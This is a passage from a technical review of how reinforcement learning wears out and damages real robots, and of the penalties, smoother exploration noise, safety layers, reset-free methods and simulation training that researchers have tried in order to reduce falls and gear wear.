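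Even after learning ended and exploration was switched off, the Greedy and ε-greedy policies would break a gear about every 12 minutes, only about a third as often as during the robot's first attempts. The final ε-greedy policy still switched the hip motor rapidly between forward and reverse. Exploration noise therefore can't be the only cause of gear fatigue.

The predicted lifetimes in minutes are unreliable. The 4.4 minutes predicted for the start of learning is close to the five minutes that the real Leo lasted, but this is probably a coincidence. The prediction leaves out falls and footsteps, and Meijdam's real gears outlived their predictions by a factor of 40. The same correction would turn the 12 minutes into about eight hours. The comparison between early and finished policies is more reliable, because an error that affects both in the same way cancels out.

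The robot did not need rough commands to score well. The finished OU-PADA policy's return was a third higher than the ε-greedy policy's, and its gears would last about 100 times as long. Ordinary learning seems to have settled on rough commands because the reward took no account of gear wear, not because they increased the return. Return and gear life conflicted only between the two highest-scoring methods, OU and OU-PADA. OU-PADA's return was about 20% lower than OU's, but its gears would last roughly 24 times as long. The interval around that last figure is very wide.

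The OU gait also harmed the robot in a way that the fatigue sum does not measure. The robot lifted its legs high, and its foot hit the floor at about 0.87 metres a second, compared with 0.66 for ε-greedy. At equal mass, that is about 70% more energy per footstep. These speeds come from only five runs per method, and they varied a lot. Koryakovskiy points out in the later thesis that the reward did not account for this damage, so the hard footsteps would continue after learning.

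### Fewer falls from slower learning

Neither study tested its methods on the real Leo, because the robot was too fragile. Both modelled a single aluminium gear, and hardened steel would withstand the knocks better. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that a faster learning algorithm might reduce both kinds of damage, since a robot that learns sooner makes fewer mistakes.

In a later experiment in Koryakovskiy's thesis, the slower of two training methods led to fewer falls. Using a different learning algorithm, a simulated Leo practised balancing its upper body, then its whole body, and only then walking. It took 1.7 hours to reach a set level of performance and fell about 2,800 times. When it practised walking from the start, it took 1.2 hours and fell about 4,100 times. Balancing was easier to learn than walking, and the skill seems to have helped the robot avoid some dangerous movements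 later.

Koryakovskiy recommends combining this kind of staged practice with PADA to offset the extra falls that PADA causes, but does not test the combination in the thesis. Even with staged practice, 2,800 falls would be far too many for the real Leo.

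## Tests of damage penalties and smoother exploration

Van Diepen (2011), in *Avoiding failure states during Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis from the Leo group, shared Schuitema's concern that too harsh a penalty for falling can make a robot too cautious to take a step. Other researchers have penalised torque, energy or sudden commands, or made the exploration noise smoother. Most of them measured falls or the smoothness of movements and commands, which are only indirect measures of damage.

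### Learning to avoid falls sooner

Van Diepen's warning was a reason for doing the research, not a result of it. The experiments used a simulated cart that had to balance a pole, not Leo, and they looked for ways to prevent falls without slowing the learning. When an ε-greedy program explores, it is as likely to pick an action that it expects to end in a fall as any other. A method called softmax makes such choices rarer:

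probability of action a = e^(Q(s,a)/T) / Σ e^(Q(s,b)/T)

The sum runs over all available actions b, and T sets how often the program picks actions with low estimates. At T = 10, it picks an action estimated at 50 points below the best one about 1/150 as often as the best one. Softmax reduced falls by about 20% when the program learned from scratch, and by about 80% when it started with estimates from an earlier simulation. Van Diepen notes that the research dealt with falling, not with preventing damage.

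Schuitema developed another of van Diepen's methods further and tried it on a simulated Leo. This modular learner splits the estimated return into two parts:

Q(s, a) = Q⁺(s, a) + Q⁻(s, a)

Q⁻ learns only from the penalty for falling, and Q⁺ learns from all the other rewards. The program picks the action with the highest sum of the two estimates. To store its estimates, it divides the possible sensor readings into cells, and each experience changes the estimate for a whole cell. The cells for Q⁻ are about 1.4 times as wide in every dimension as those for Q⁺. With Leo's ten sensor readings, each Q⁻ cell is about 35 times as large, so the program learns from one fall to avoid many similar situations.

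At first this did not help. The simulated robot learned not to fall before it learned to step, and spent long periods standing almost still. It had become too cautious, as van Diepen had feared, although the fall penalty was no larger than before. Schuitema solved this by starting all the estimates at about −20, so that a step that had used some energy was no longer rated worse than actions the robot had never tried.

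With this change, the robot fell 834 times before reaching 63% of its final performance, compared with 1,561 times for the ordinary learner. Some of this 47% reduction may come from the new starting values, which the ordinary learner apparently did not have. Using large cells for all the rewards reduced falls by 35%, so separating the fall penalty may have contributed less than generalizing more broadly from each fall. The modular learner had the fewest falls per hour in the long run, but it walked more slowly than the versions that used large cells without separating the rewards.

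Schuitema's experiment shows that a robot can learn with fewer falls, but not how much damage this would prevent, because every fall counted as equally harmful, however hard the robot landed.

### What torque, energy and smoothness penalties miss

A fall penalty does not reduce wear between falls, so many reward functions also subtract a small amount at every step. The table gives common forms of three such penalties. In the formulas, τ is a joint's torque, ω its speed, a its command and h the time between decisions. The sums run over all joints, and the designer chooses the weight c.

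| Penalty | Formula | What it discourages | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | c Σ τ² | Motor heating | Gear knocks when torque changes sign |
| Energy | c Σ \|τω\|h | Mechanical work | Heating while a joint is still |
| Change of action | c Σ (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)² | Sudden commands | Steady overload |

A motor that applies 2 newton metres while its joint turns at 3 radians per second does 6 joules of work every second. If an obstacle holds the joint still while the motor keeps pushing just as hard, the torque penalty stays the same, but the energy penalty drops to zero, like the speed penalties on the robot hands. Leo's reward avoided this problem by counting electrical energy, which includes the energy the motor loses as heat.

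The change-of-action penalty comes closest to penalizing gear knocks. If commands run from −1 to 1, the penalty for a full reversal is 4c in one jump but only about 0.67c in six equal steps. It therefore encourages the gradual reversals that Meijdam's PADA method enforces by a fixed rule. But the penalty is the same for a change from 1 to 0.5 as for a change from 0.25 to −0.25. If the commands set the torque, only the second change reverses its direction and makes the gears knock.

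All three can also miss the load of a hard landing. A penalty can include that load only if a sensor measures it or a simulator calculates it, as in DeepMind's soccer training.

### Limits that widen as the robot learns

Smith, Cao and Levine (2023), in *Grow Your Limits*, found that a penalty for large actions can stop a robot from learning its task. When they subtracted the squared size of the commands from a simulated robot dog's reward, the robot earned a high return without walking forwards. Their alternative leaves the reward alone and changes what the policy maximises:

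Q(s, a) − 10 Σ max(0, |a| − ε)

Here a is the command for one joint, measured from a default pose, and ε is the current limit. The penalty is zero for commands within the limit, which leaves the robot free to take small steps, and it grows the further a command exceeds the limit. The two penalties differ in both shape and where they apply, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

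The limit widens a little at every decision. A second network learns to predict the next sensor readings, and when its error passes a threshold, the limit shrinks by 10% and then widens again. Seven such errors in a row, which would take about a third of a second, would roughly halve the limit. A robot that steps onto unfamiliar ground therefore quickly returns to smaller movements.

The team trained a real Unitree Go1 robot dog for about 80 minutes with these widening limits, and again with the narrow fixed limits from *A Walk in the Park*. The robot's average speed peaked at 0.62 metres a second with widening limits and 0.44 with fixed ones. They also tried training with no limits, but the robot moved too aggressively for them to collect even a small amount of data. This is good evidence that unrestricted exploration was impractical on this robot, but they do not report that anything broke.

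In later tests, the policy trained with widening limits was about twice as fast as the other on grass and on a slippery ramp, and almost four times as fast on a foam mattress. It also fell less often. When the researchers froze one thigh joint, it did worse until it had a few minutes of extra training.

Smith and colleagues chose their method partly because falls and large torques can damage a robot, but they compared only falls, speed and return. The faster gait could do more or less damage than the slower one. At 0.62 metres a second, the body has about twice the kinetic energy it has at 0.44, but the slower policy dragged its feet, which could wear them down. The researchers also smoothed the commands with a filter. They say the method is not a proper safety mechanism because it does not try to prevent every failure. They consider this acceptable for a small robot, but possibly a more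 serious problem for larger ones.

### Tying the noise to the robot's state

Even small movements can be rough if they change direction at every decision. Standard exploration adds a fresh random number to each command:

command = μ(s) + noiseₜ

Here μ(s) is the policy's preferred command in state s. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two successive draws has a standard deviation of about 0.42. On a scale from −1 to 1, the command therefore typically shifts by about a fifth of the full range from one decision to the next, even if the robot has barely moved. These sudden changes produce jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. They also make exploration less effective, because a heavy limb responds slowly and successive pushes partly cancel out.

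Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, proposed generalized state-dependent exploration, or gSDE:

command = μ(s) + θz(s)

The vector z(s) holds the numbers that the policy network calculates from the sensor readings just before its output. The program draws the weights θ at random and keeps them for n decisions. During that time, the same state gets the same noise, and similar states usually get similar noise. The program then draws new weights, which can cause a jump in the noise. With n = 1, it draws new weights at every decision, as in standard exploration. With a large n, the commands are smoother, but the robot may try too few different movements.

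To measure smoothness, they used a continuity cost:

C = 100 × average of ((aₜ₊₁ − aₜ) / full range)²

The measure is 0 for a constant command and 100 for one that jumps between its limits at every step. Raffin and colleagues describe it as a proxy for wear. They trained each of four simulated walking robots ten times with each kind of noise. The table gives the average results for two of them, the four-legged Ant and the one-legged Hopper.

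| Exploration | Ant: return | Ant: continuity cost | Hopper: return | Hopper: continuity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2,600 | 2.0 | 1,661 | 1.8 |
| New noise at every step | 3,394 | 5.1 | 2,434 | 3.6 |
| Slowly drifting noise | 2,849 | 2.3 | 2,200 | 2.1 |
| Noise in the network's weights | 3,294 | 2.1 | 1,685 | 2.2 |
| gSDE, new weights every 8 steps | 3,459 | 3.9 | 2,646 | 2.4 |
| gSDE, new weights every 64 steps | 3,160 | 3.5 | 2,476 | 2.0 |
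| gSDE, new weights every episode | 3,044 | 2.6 | 2,503 | 1.8 |

When gSDE drew new noise weights every eight steps, its continuity cost was 15% to 33% lower than that of standard noise across the four robots, and its average return was the highest on three of them. But removing the noise entirely lowered the continuity cost by only 46% to 61%. The remaining cost came from the policy's own commands, so smoother noise can't make training completely smooth.

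The continuity cost may also be a poor measure of the wear a method prevents. Halving every change in the commands divides this cost by four. If the stress in the gears also halved, fatigue in an aluminium gear like the one Meijdam modelled would fall by a factor of about fourteen. A hard footstep may cause wear without adding anything to the continuity cost.

### Damaged tendons on a real robot

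The best evidence that standard noise damages hardware comes from David, a humanoid robot at the German Aerospace Center with a flexible neck moved by four tendons. The program had to turn the head to a target pose by changing the force in each tendon by up to 5 newtons, 30 times a second. Raffin and colleagues first tried standard noise but stopped early because the rapid changes were damaging the tendons. They expected the tendons to break from friction against the bearings.

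They then trained two policies for two hours each, one with gSDE and the other with standard noise and a filter that smoothed the commands. The table compares these policies with a controller based on a mathematical model of the neck. Jitter is the average change from one time step to the next.

| Controller | Position error | Orientation error | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| gSDE | 2.65 mm | 2.85° | 0.20° |
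| Standard noise with a filter | 1.98 mm | 3.53° | 0.38° |
| Model-based | 1.32 mm | 2.90° | 0.16° |

The stopped run shows that exploration noise can damage hardware within a single experiment, even when a robot cannot fall. But Raffin and colleagues did not compare how fast the tendons wore under different kinds of noise. The filter also allowed two hours of training, so the experiment was possible without gSDE. The clearest advantage of gSDE was that the robot moved more smoothly under the finished policy.

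Two other robots learned with gSDE, without a simulator or a filter. A four-legged robot with elastic joints, called bert, learned to walk in about eight hours of practice over several days, with a treadmill to help return it to its starting position. A model car learned to drive around a track in less than 30 minutes. The team did not report a comparison with standard noise on either robot, so these results show that learning with gSDE is practical but do not show how much damage it prevents.

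In the abstract of a later doctoral thesis, *Enabling Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, Raffin (2025) lists "broken actuators" among the problems of learning on hardware, alongside manual resets and time delays. Raffin warns in the introduction that exploration can cause significant wear, and in the preface thanks the David and bert teams for helping to repair the robots. These remarks confirm that hardware broke or needed repairs during the research, but not how often or whether exploration was the cause.

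Raffin also tried to reduce wear by shortening the training. For David's neck, Raffin first trained a model to predict the head's pose, then inverted it to get a rough controller. Reinforcement learning only had to improve on that controller.

### Coloured noise

Noise can also be smooth without depending on the robot's state. Coloured noise has power proportional to 1/f^β at frequency f. White noise, like the standard noise above, has β = 0 and is equally strong at all frequencies. A larger β makes slow changes more dominant, as in pink noise (β = 1) and red noise (β = 2).

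López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to...Red?*, ran 6,000 simulated training runs to compare white noise, 48 other constant or gradually changing colours, and gSDE. A simulated arm had to reach for a target, push a block, or pick one up and place it, and a simulated hand had to rotate a block. The measure of jerk was:

j = average of (aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂)²

Jerk is zero when a command stays constant or changes at a steady rate. For white noise, it averages six times the variance of a single command. When only noise drove the arm, red noise reduced jerk from 2.35 to 0.12 and moved the gripper more than twice as far from its starting point.

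The table shows the results during training, combined over the four tasks. Learning efficiency is the average success rate over all of training. The last two columns give differences from white noise, in standard deviations of the white-noise runs.

| Noise | Jerk relative to white noise | Learning efficiency | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Pink | 0.53 | +0.35 | 0.00 |
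| Red | 0.32 | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| gSDE | 0.44 | −0.75 | −0.52 |

López and Cruz recommend red noise as the default for this kind of robot learning. But most of its advantage in learning came from the simple reaching task, and learning on the pick-and-place task was significantly slower with 15 of the 48 noise colours than with white noise. The comparison may also be unfair to gSDE, because its weights changed only once per episode, every 50 or 100 steps. Raffin and colleagues usually got better returns when the weights changed every eight steps.

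Exploration noise can be much smoother late in training without slowing learning, which is a more useful finding for hardware. Ending training with red noise instead of white noise reduced jerk by 40% to 51%, depending on the task, with no significant effect on success. If this also holds on real robots, much of the roughness in later training is unnecessary.

López and Cruz acknowledge that they tested only simulated robots and calculated jerk from the commands, not from the movement of the robot's body. Their arm and hand also could not fall over. Red noise may be a poor choice for a walking robot, even if it causes less gear wear, because slowly drifting noise made the simulated Leo fall far more often.

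### Low jerk and frequent collisions

The type of command also affects how smoothly a robot moves. In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation and ran them without exploration on a real Franka arm. The policies controlled either the joints or the pose of the gripper, and each command set either a speed or a small change in position. The table gives the medians for ten attempts to push a block with each type of command.

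| Command | Distance pushed | Jerk (m/s³) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper position change | 0.050 m | 60.3 | 0 |
| Gripper speed | 0.000 m | 24.9 | 2.5 |
| Joint position change | 0.104 m | 24.4 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 0.405 m | 14.3 | 8 |

The policy with the least jerk had the most collisions, mainly because the gripper hit the edges of the block hard. In simulation, however, the joint-speed policies had ended training with both the least jerk and the fewest collisions with the floor. Azimi and colleagues attribute the gentler contact under position commands to a controller they had tuned to be less stiff.

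The comparison is not entirely fair to joint-speed commands, because that policy pushed the block about four times as far as the next best policy, which probably gave it more opportunities to hit the block. But its low jerk may be partly due to slower movement, because the team scaled its speed commands down to 15% of their simulated size for the real pushing task and left the joint position changes at full size.

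Azimi and colleagues counted collisions but did not measure damage, and a light touch may do no harm. Still, a collision can load the gears and fingers even when the arm moves smoothly towards the object. Of these pushing policies, the one with the least jerk collided most, so choosing by jerk alone would have favoured it.

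## Tests of safety layers and of learning without human resets

Penalties and smoother noise change how the learned policy behaves. A safety layer is a component outside the policy that blocks, limits or replaces the dangerous actions it proposes. Google's grasping arms had a simple one, a force limit that stopped a movement after an impact. Stopping is often the wrong response for a walking robot, which falls over if it freezes in mid-stride, so its safety layer needs to be able to keep it from falling.

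### A second policy that catches the robot

At Google, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, gave a robot dog two policies. The learner policy practises the task, and the recovery policy only brings the robot back to a steady stance. A fixed rule determines which one is in control:

1. At every step, the software checks the body's height, tilt and speed against a list of conditions that usually come before a fall, called the trigger set.
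2. If any condition holds, the recovery policy takes over. For the real robot, a Unitree A1, the conditions were a body height outside 20 to 30 centimetres, a tilt of more than about 15 degrees, a sideways speed above 0.5 metres a second, and a sideways roll faster than about 29 degrees a second.
3. Before giving control back, the software predicts what the robot would do under the learner policy. It uses a simplified model, s′ = As + Ba, in which s is the position and motion of the body, a is the action, and A and B are tables of numbers that depend on the gait. It applies the formula w times to look w steps ahead.
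4. If none of the predicted states is in the trigger set, the learner policy gets control back. Otherwise the recovery policy continues.

Without the prediction, control can switch rapidly back and forth at the edge of the trigger set. After each takeover, the program stores the action the learner policy had proposed and subtracts one point from the reward, so training also discourages takeovers.

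In simulation, looking further ahead prevented more falls. The table shows the results for walking with the feet close together, which makes a robot dog less stable.

| Look-ahead | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 0.16 seconds | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 0.32 seconds | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |

The trigger set, meaning the states in which the robot hands over control, is harder to get right. When Yang and colleagues halved the permitted sideways speed and roll rate, falls dropped by 18%, from 335 to 275, but the reward dropped by 57%. A robot that hands over control too readily gets little practice. The drop in falls may be due to chance, because the paper gives the spread for the 335 falls as 34 in one table and 234 in another, and the drop of 60 is well within the larger figure.

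### Three tasks on a real robot dog

The team then trained the A1 on three tasks.

| Task | Minutes of training | Falls | Share of steps under the recovery policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with little energy | 45 | 0 | Fell from 20% to almost 0% | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| Walking with the feet close together | 29 | 0 | 6.8% at the start | Feet 9 cm apart, 41% closer than normal |
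| Balancing on two legs | 28 | 4 | Fell from 82.5% to 67.5% | Up to four jumps in a row |

The paper reports only that the robot fell fewer than five times in the balancing task. Yang (2022) gives the exact number in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, a post on Google's research blog. Nobody had to reposition the robot by hand in the two walking tasks.

The A1 walked for 74 minutes without a fall, which is a very good record given that the HoneyBadger fell about once a minute, but the A1 had an easier start. Its policy adjusted features of the gait, such as the stepping frequency and the position of the feet, while a conventional controller calculated the joint torques. For the balancing task, the policy had also been trained in simulation. The 74 minutes without a fall are also compatible with a true rate of up to about one fall every 25 minutes.

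Yang and colleagues did not run a full hardware comparison with other methods. They report that methods without a recovery policy could not complete ten attempts without a fall, which suggests that the safety layer made a large difference, but they do not say how many falls there were. With Recovery RL, an earlier method that also has a recovery policy, the robot did not fall in its first ten attempts at walking with its feet close together. But the recovery policy was in control for 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% in Yang and colleagues' method, so the learner policy got much less practice.

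The real robot could not compute the predictions fast enough, so the team set w to zero and let the recovery policy run for one second at a time. The hardware results therefore do not test the prediction rule, and the trigger set and recovery policy must have prevented the falls without it.

The safety layer's recovery controller and trigger set both required knowledge of the robot. A recovery policy learned in simulation worked less well on the A1 than a conventional controller, which relies on a model of the robot's body. The team tuned the trigger set by running a random policy on the real robot until they found limits that kept it upright. The table does not include any falls during that tuning. Setting up such a layer would be harder for an unfamiliar robot, or for a task whose dangers are less obvious than tipping over.

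The safety layer also gives little protection against slow wear. Its conditions cover only the body's posture and speed, not motor temperature or gear load. In the balancing task, the recovery policy was in control for most of the training, and it prevented falls by throwing the robot's raised legs down and outwards. Under the finished policy, the robot stayed up by jumping, landing on two feet each time. These recoveries and landings load the legs, although they do not count as falls.

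Motor temperature would be simple to add to the conditions that trigger an intervention, because many motors measure it. Gear fatigue is harder to guard against, because there may be no single dangerous moment at which to intervene.

### How a takeover can mislead the program

A takeover can also distort what the program learns. Suppose the learner policy proposes a lunge, but the recovery policy plants the feet instead, and the robot stays up and keeps earning reward. An ordinary update may then credit the lunge for that reward. The one-point deduction in Yang and colleagues' method works against this error but does not remove it.

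Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, derived a correction for learning methods that adjust the policy directly:

change in policy ∝ average of [return × Σ mₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the learner policy picks action aₜ in state sₜ, and ∇log π is the change to the network that makes that action more likely. mₜ is 1 when the learner policy is in control and 0 when the recovery policy is. The return still includes reward earned while the recovery policy is in control, but the update uses only the actions that the learner policy chose.

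In simulation, a Unitree Go1 robot dog fell about a twentieth as often during training with the full method as with a standard algorithm, and it walked at least as well afterwards. The four-legged Ant fell about a fortieth as often. Daneshmand and colleagues assume that a good recovery controller already exists, but the Ant's was unreliable, and 8.7% of its rescues ended in a fall. They also assume that the controller stays on after training, so the finished policy may fall more often without it.

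### A limit on tilt, with a price that adjusts itself

A recovery policy takes over once the robot has begun to tip. Constrained learning trains the policy itself to stay within a limit. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, used it on a four-legged robot called Minitaur. (Ha had earlier led the Snapbot experiments.) The program has to maximise the return on the condition that the average of f is at least zero:

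f = min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|)

Pitch is the body's tilt forwards or backwards, and roll is its tilt to the side. f is the margin left before the robot exceeds one of the limits. A robot with a pitch of 20 degrees and a roll of 10 has an f of −5 degrees. The condition limits tilt as a stand-in for falls.

To enforce the condition, the program adds the margin to the reward at a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximises the sum of r + λf. It also keeps adjusting the price:

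λ ← max(0, λ − ηf̄)

Here f̄ is the average margin in the stored experience and η is a small step size. If the robot has been tilting too far, f̄ is negative and λ rises, which gives staying upright more weight. Once the robot is well within the limits, λ falls and progress gets more weight again. Schuitema had to find a fall penalty for Leo that was neither too low nor too high, and this rule is meant to find that balance automatically.

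However, a robot can satisfy the condition and still keep falling over, because the condition applies to its average margin. If the robot has a margin of 10 degrees for 90% of the time and lies on its side with a margin of −60 degrees for the other 10%, its average margin is still 3 degrees.

In simulation, the robot fell about 40 times while learning to walk with this method, compared with more than 100 times without any safety term. A fixed penalty with a well-chosen weight reduced this to about 10 falls, but a weight 100 times as large interfered with the task. The advantage of the adjustable penalty is that nobody has to find the right weight by trial and error on a real robot. A team with a realistic simulator might do better to find a good fixed weight in simulation.

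### Fewer resets, but still many falls

The same study aimed to train the robot without people carrying it back to its starting point. Minitaur learned separate policies for walking forwards and backwards, and before each attempt the software picked the one that would move it towards the centre of the training area. The Open Ant's back-and-forth task later used a similar idea with a single policy. In simulation, a robot trained this way left the area only 5% to 10% as often as one that practised a single direction.

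The table compares Ha and colleagues' results on the real robot with those of an earlier walking experiment led by Haarnoja.

| Experiment | Policies learned | Hours | Manual resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier experiment, flat ground | 1 | 2 | More than 100 |
| Flat ground | 2 | 1.5 | None in two runs, two in a third |
| Soft mattress | 2 | 5.5 | 20 to 30 |
| Rubber doormats with crevices | 2 | 4.5 | 20 to 30 |

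Training on the mattress and the doormats needed more resets, mainly because those training areas were smaller. Sometimes a foot also got stuck so firmly in a crevice that the robot could not get up.

Minitaur still fell often when it trained without manual resets. An earlier version of the paper describes one session on flat ground, apparently about an hour and a half long, in which the robot fell 16 times and flipped over 33 times, or roughly one failure every two minutes. A hand-written routine stood it up again all 49 times. Ha and colleagues estimate that the robot would also have left the training area 40 times if it had practised only one direction. Without the routine and the practice in more than one direction, a person would have had to step in about 89 times, which is close to the hundred or so resets of the earlier experiment. Most of the saving seems to have come from automating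 resets rather than preventing failures. The team never trained the real robot without the tilt limit, so the limit's effect on falls is known only from simulation.

Minitaur could probably withstand these falls better than Leo. It weighs about 7 kg, but it has no gear teeth to break because its motors turn the legs directly, an arrangement Schuitema had suggested after Leo's breakages. The team filtered out rapid changes in the commands to reduce motor wear from jerky exploration. They also fixed a cardboard box under the body, which gave the legs room to move after a fall and kept the motors from overheating as they pushed.

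### Learning to undo each attempt

Ha and colleagues wrote the stand-up routine by hand. Other researchers have tried to make the robot learn its own way back, which is part of what they call reset-free learning. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to return to the starting state. The two take turns, and the reset policy's estimates also work as a safety layer. Before the robot carries out an action from the forward policy, the program checks whether

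Q_reset(s, a) < Q_min

If the reset policy earns 1 point for getting back and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is roughly the estimated chance of getting back after action a. When this chance is below the threshold Q_min, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. A person has to help only after several failed attempts to return.

The robot learns these estimates from experience, so the danger zone does not have to be known in advance, as it does for Yang and colleagues' trigger set. But the estimates can be badly wrong early in training, when the robot is most likely to do something harmful. Eysenbach and colleagues trained several estimators and suggested cancelling an action if any of them gave a low value, though the robot may then explore too little.

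All tests of the method were in simulation. On a small grid with squares that the program could enter but not leave, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of outside resets by 78%. An arm pushing a puck needed half as many resets as with ordinary training, and a robot running beside a cliff needed about a tenth as many.

The method treats an action as safe if the robot can undo it. This works for moving a puck but not for wear. A leg can swing out and return to exactly the same angle with its gears slightly more worn, and the reset would still count as a complete success.

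A robot can also learn several tasks that reset one another. Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, trained a four-fingered hand with 16 joints, mounted on a robot arm, to turn an object in its palm. When the hand dropped the object, the program switched, without human help, to practising how to push it back to the middle of the table, then how to lift it, and then how to flip it into the palm. If a lift failed, the program returned to the pushing task. The researchers wrote the rules for choosing the next task, and the program learned a separate policy for each task. The hand trained for more than 60 hours without interruption.

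This was possible partly because the team had built a tough hand, which they report can work for more than 100 hours on tasks with a lot of contact before anything breaks. The ROBEL robots lost one motor for every 483 hours of training, and at that rate a 60-hour run would have about a 12% chance of losing one. Shadow Hands like the one that kept breaking at OpenAI would have been poorly suited to this kind of training.

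### Wear during unattended hours

Manual resets are slow, but they limit wear by limiting how long a robot can train. Back pain from resetting stopped two of Google's experiments after a few hours. Learning without human resets removes this limit, so a robot can wear its parts far more. The gearboxes that Meijdam tested with random commands lasted about 3 hours and 20 minutes on average. A robot that used its gearboxes the same way for 60 hours would wear out about 18.

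There may also be nobody in the room to notice when something goes wrong. Leo learned to kick itself during a coffee break. A person who has to pick a robot up 49 times will probably notice a loose screw or a hot motor, but an automatic stand-up routine won't detect either unless it has sensors and checks for them.

*Practice Is Not Free*, from November 2026, counts robot time, wear and human attention against each practice attempt. Its review of earlier work found no method that weighed all three when choosing what a real robot should practise next. A robot that doesn't weigh them might spend a night practising a skill that improves slowly and wears down its fingers.

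Recent systems make unattended practice easier to set up. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) uses models that process images and text to run the practice loop. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI coding agents write the reset routines. One routine finds a graphics card in a computer's motherboard, pulls it out and carries it to a parking position so the robot can practise inserting it again. The routine checks the grip by measuring torque and plans paths that avoid collisions. These precautions should prevent some accidents during the reset, but they do not measure the wear from repeating the task.

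### Walking on with a missing leg

A robot could also learn to work around any damage it can't avoid. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016), in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, tested this on a six-legged robot after removing its middle right leg, which left it with the same problem as a robot that had damaged itself.

The preparation took place before the damage. A simulation of the intact robot produced about 1,500 different movements, each lasting three seconds, and recorded where each one would take the robot. The damaged robot then repeated a short cycle:

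1. A planner searches for a sequence of movements that leads to the target. Hitting an obstacle costs ten times as much as reaching the target earns.
2. The robot carries out only the first movement in the sequence.
3. The program compares where the robot ended up with where the simulation had predicted, and corrects its predictions for similar movements.
4. The planner starts again from wherever the robot now stands, so nobody has to carry it back.

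In an open arena with targets about 2.8 metres apart, the robot typically needed 13 movements to reach each target, compared with 28 when it used the same planner without learning. With an obstacle in the middle of the arena, it needed 18 with learning and 25 without. The team ran each test five times and never had to intervene. At 13 movements per target, reaching ten targets takes about six and a half minutes of walking, which leaves little time for further damage.

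The robot could choose only from movements that worked for an intact body, so it may have missed a better gait for five legs. It also needed a map of the arena and cameras that tracked its position. In simulations with various kinds of damage, robots recovered about 52% to 80% of their original performance.

Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues suggest running the method continuously, so that a robot also adapts to gradual wear. This could keep a worn robot useful for longer, but it could also hide the wear. If a robot compensates for a worn leg and still walks smoothly, its owner has less reason to inspect it, and its other legs may have to carry more weight.

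### Training wheels and a supporting arm

Some laboratories make the first attempts physically easier. Heim, Ruppert and colleagues (2017), in *Shaping in Practice*, tested what they call training wheels, which are temporary changes to the robot that they remove as it learns. Their robot was a single hopping leg on a boom. The hip followed a simple rhythm:

hip angle = θ₀ + θ₁ sin(ωt)

The program had to find the swing centre, θ₀, and swing size, θ₁, that made the leg hop fastest. It received no reward for settings that led to potentially damaging behaviour, such as landing on the ankle. The "training wheels" removed some of the 600-gram robot's weight.

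| Weight of the robot | Share of settings that earned any reward |
|---|---|
| 415 g | 46% |
| 505 g | 25% |
| 600 g (full weight) | 20% |

With less weight, the program was more likely to start from a setting that worked at all, and could improve from there. Learning then took about 10 minutes, including the return to full weight. The team added the weight back in two stages because the best setting at 415 g only just worked at 600 g.

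Heim and colleagues also tested settings across the whole range and found a danger that the training wheels did not remove. At every weight, the fastest hopping was next to a "cliff" where the reward suddenly dropped to zero. Beyond it, large swings tended to make the leg crash violently and damage the hardware. A program that keeps optimizing for speed will therefore explore close to the most harmful settings just as it gets good at the task. They kept the rhythm slower than the leg could manage to make these crashes less violent. They did not compare the damage with and without training wheels.

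The robot arm that held up the ToddlerBot humanoid worked on the same principle. When Hu and colleagues kept the arm high throughout training, the humanoid's reward rose quickly because the robot could lean on the ropes, but the reward collapsed when they lowered the arm for the test and the support suddenly ended. An arm that stayed in one place instead of following the robot often dragged it backwards and made learning worse. Training worked best when the arm moved with the robot and gradually reduced its support.

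The arm can carry only 5 kg, which is enough for ToddlerBot but far too little for a full-sized humanoid. Hu and colleagues suggest using a large industrial arm or an overhead crane for larger robots. They also note that their system cannot measure the force between the feet and the ground. The arm's sensor detects when the robot pulls on the ropes, so it can help prevent a fall, but it can miss a hard footstep. A force plate under the treadmill would measure the force of each step.

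## Training in simulation and what it leaves out

The surest way to spare a robot the falls of early training is to train the policy in simulation. *Berkeley Humanoid* (Liao, Zhang et al., 2024) describes this as the dominant approach to learned walking. The policy has usually stopped learning before it runs on the robot, but it can still damage the hardware, and most simulators do not model wear.

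### ANYmal and the learned motor model

Policies that walked well in a simulator often failed on a real robot. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) found a way to avoid this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 32 kg. They did not train on the robot itself because complex skills typically take weeks or months of practice, and a controller can suddenly behave chaotically while it is learning.

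ANYmal's rigid parts were easy to simulate, but its motors were not. Each joint has a motor, a gearbox and a spring, and commands pass through several layers of software that add delays. The team measured the combined effect and had a neural network learn it:

1. They moved the robot's feet in waves of varying size and speed while somebody disturbed the robot by hand. The 12 joints produced more than a million measurements in under four minutes.
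2. They trained a small network, called an actuator network, to predict a joint's torque. Its inputs were the joint's speed and its distance from the commanded angle, both at that moment and over the previous 0.02 seconds.
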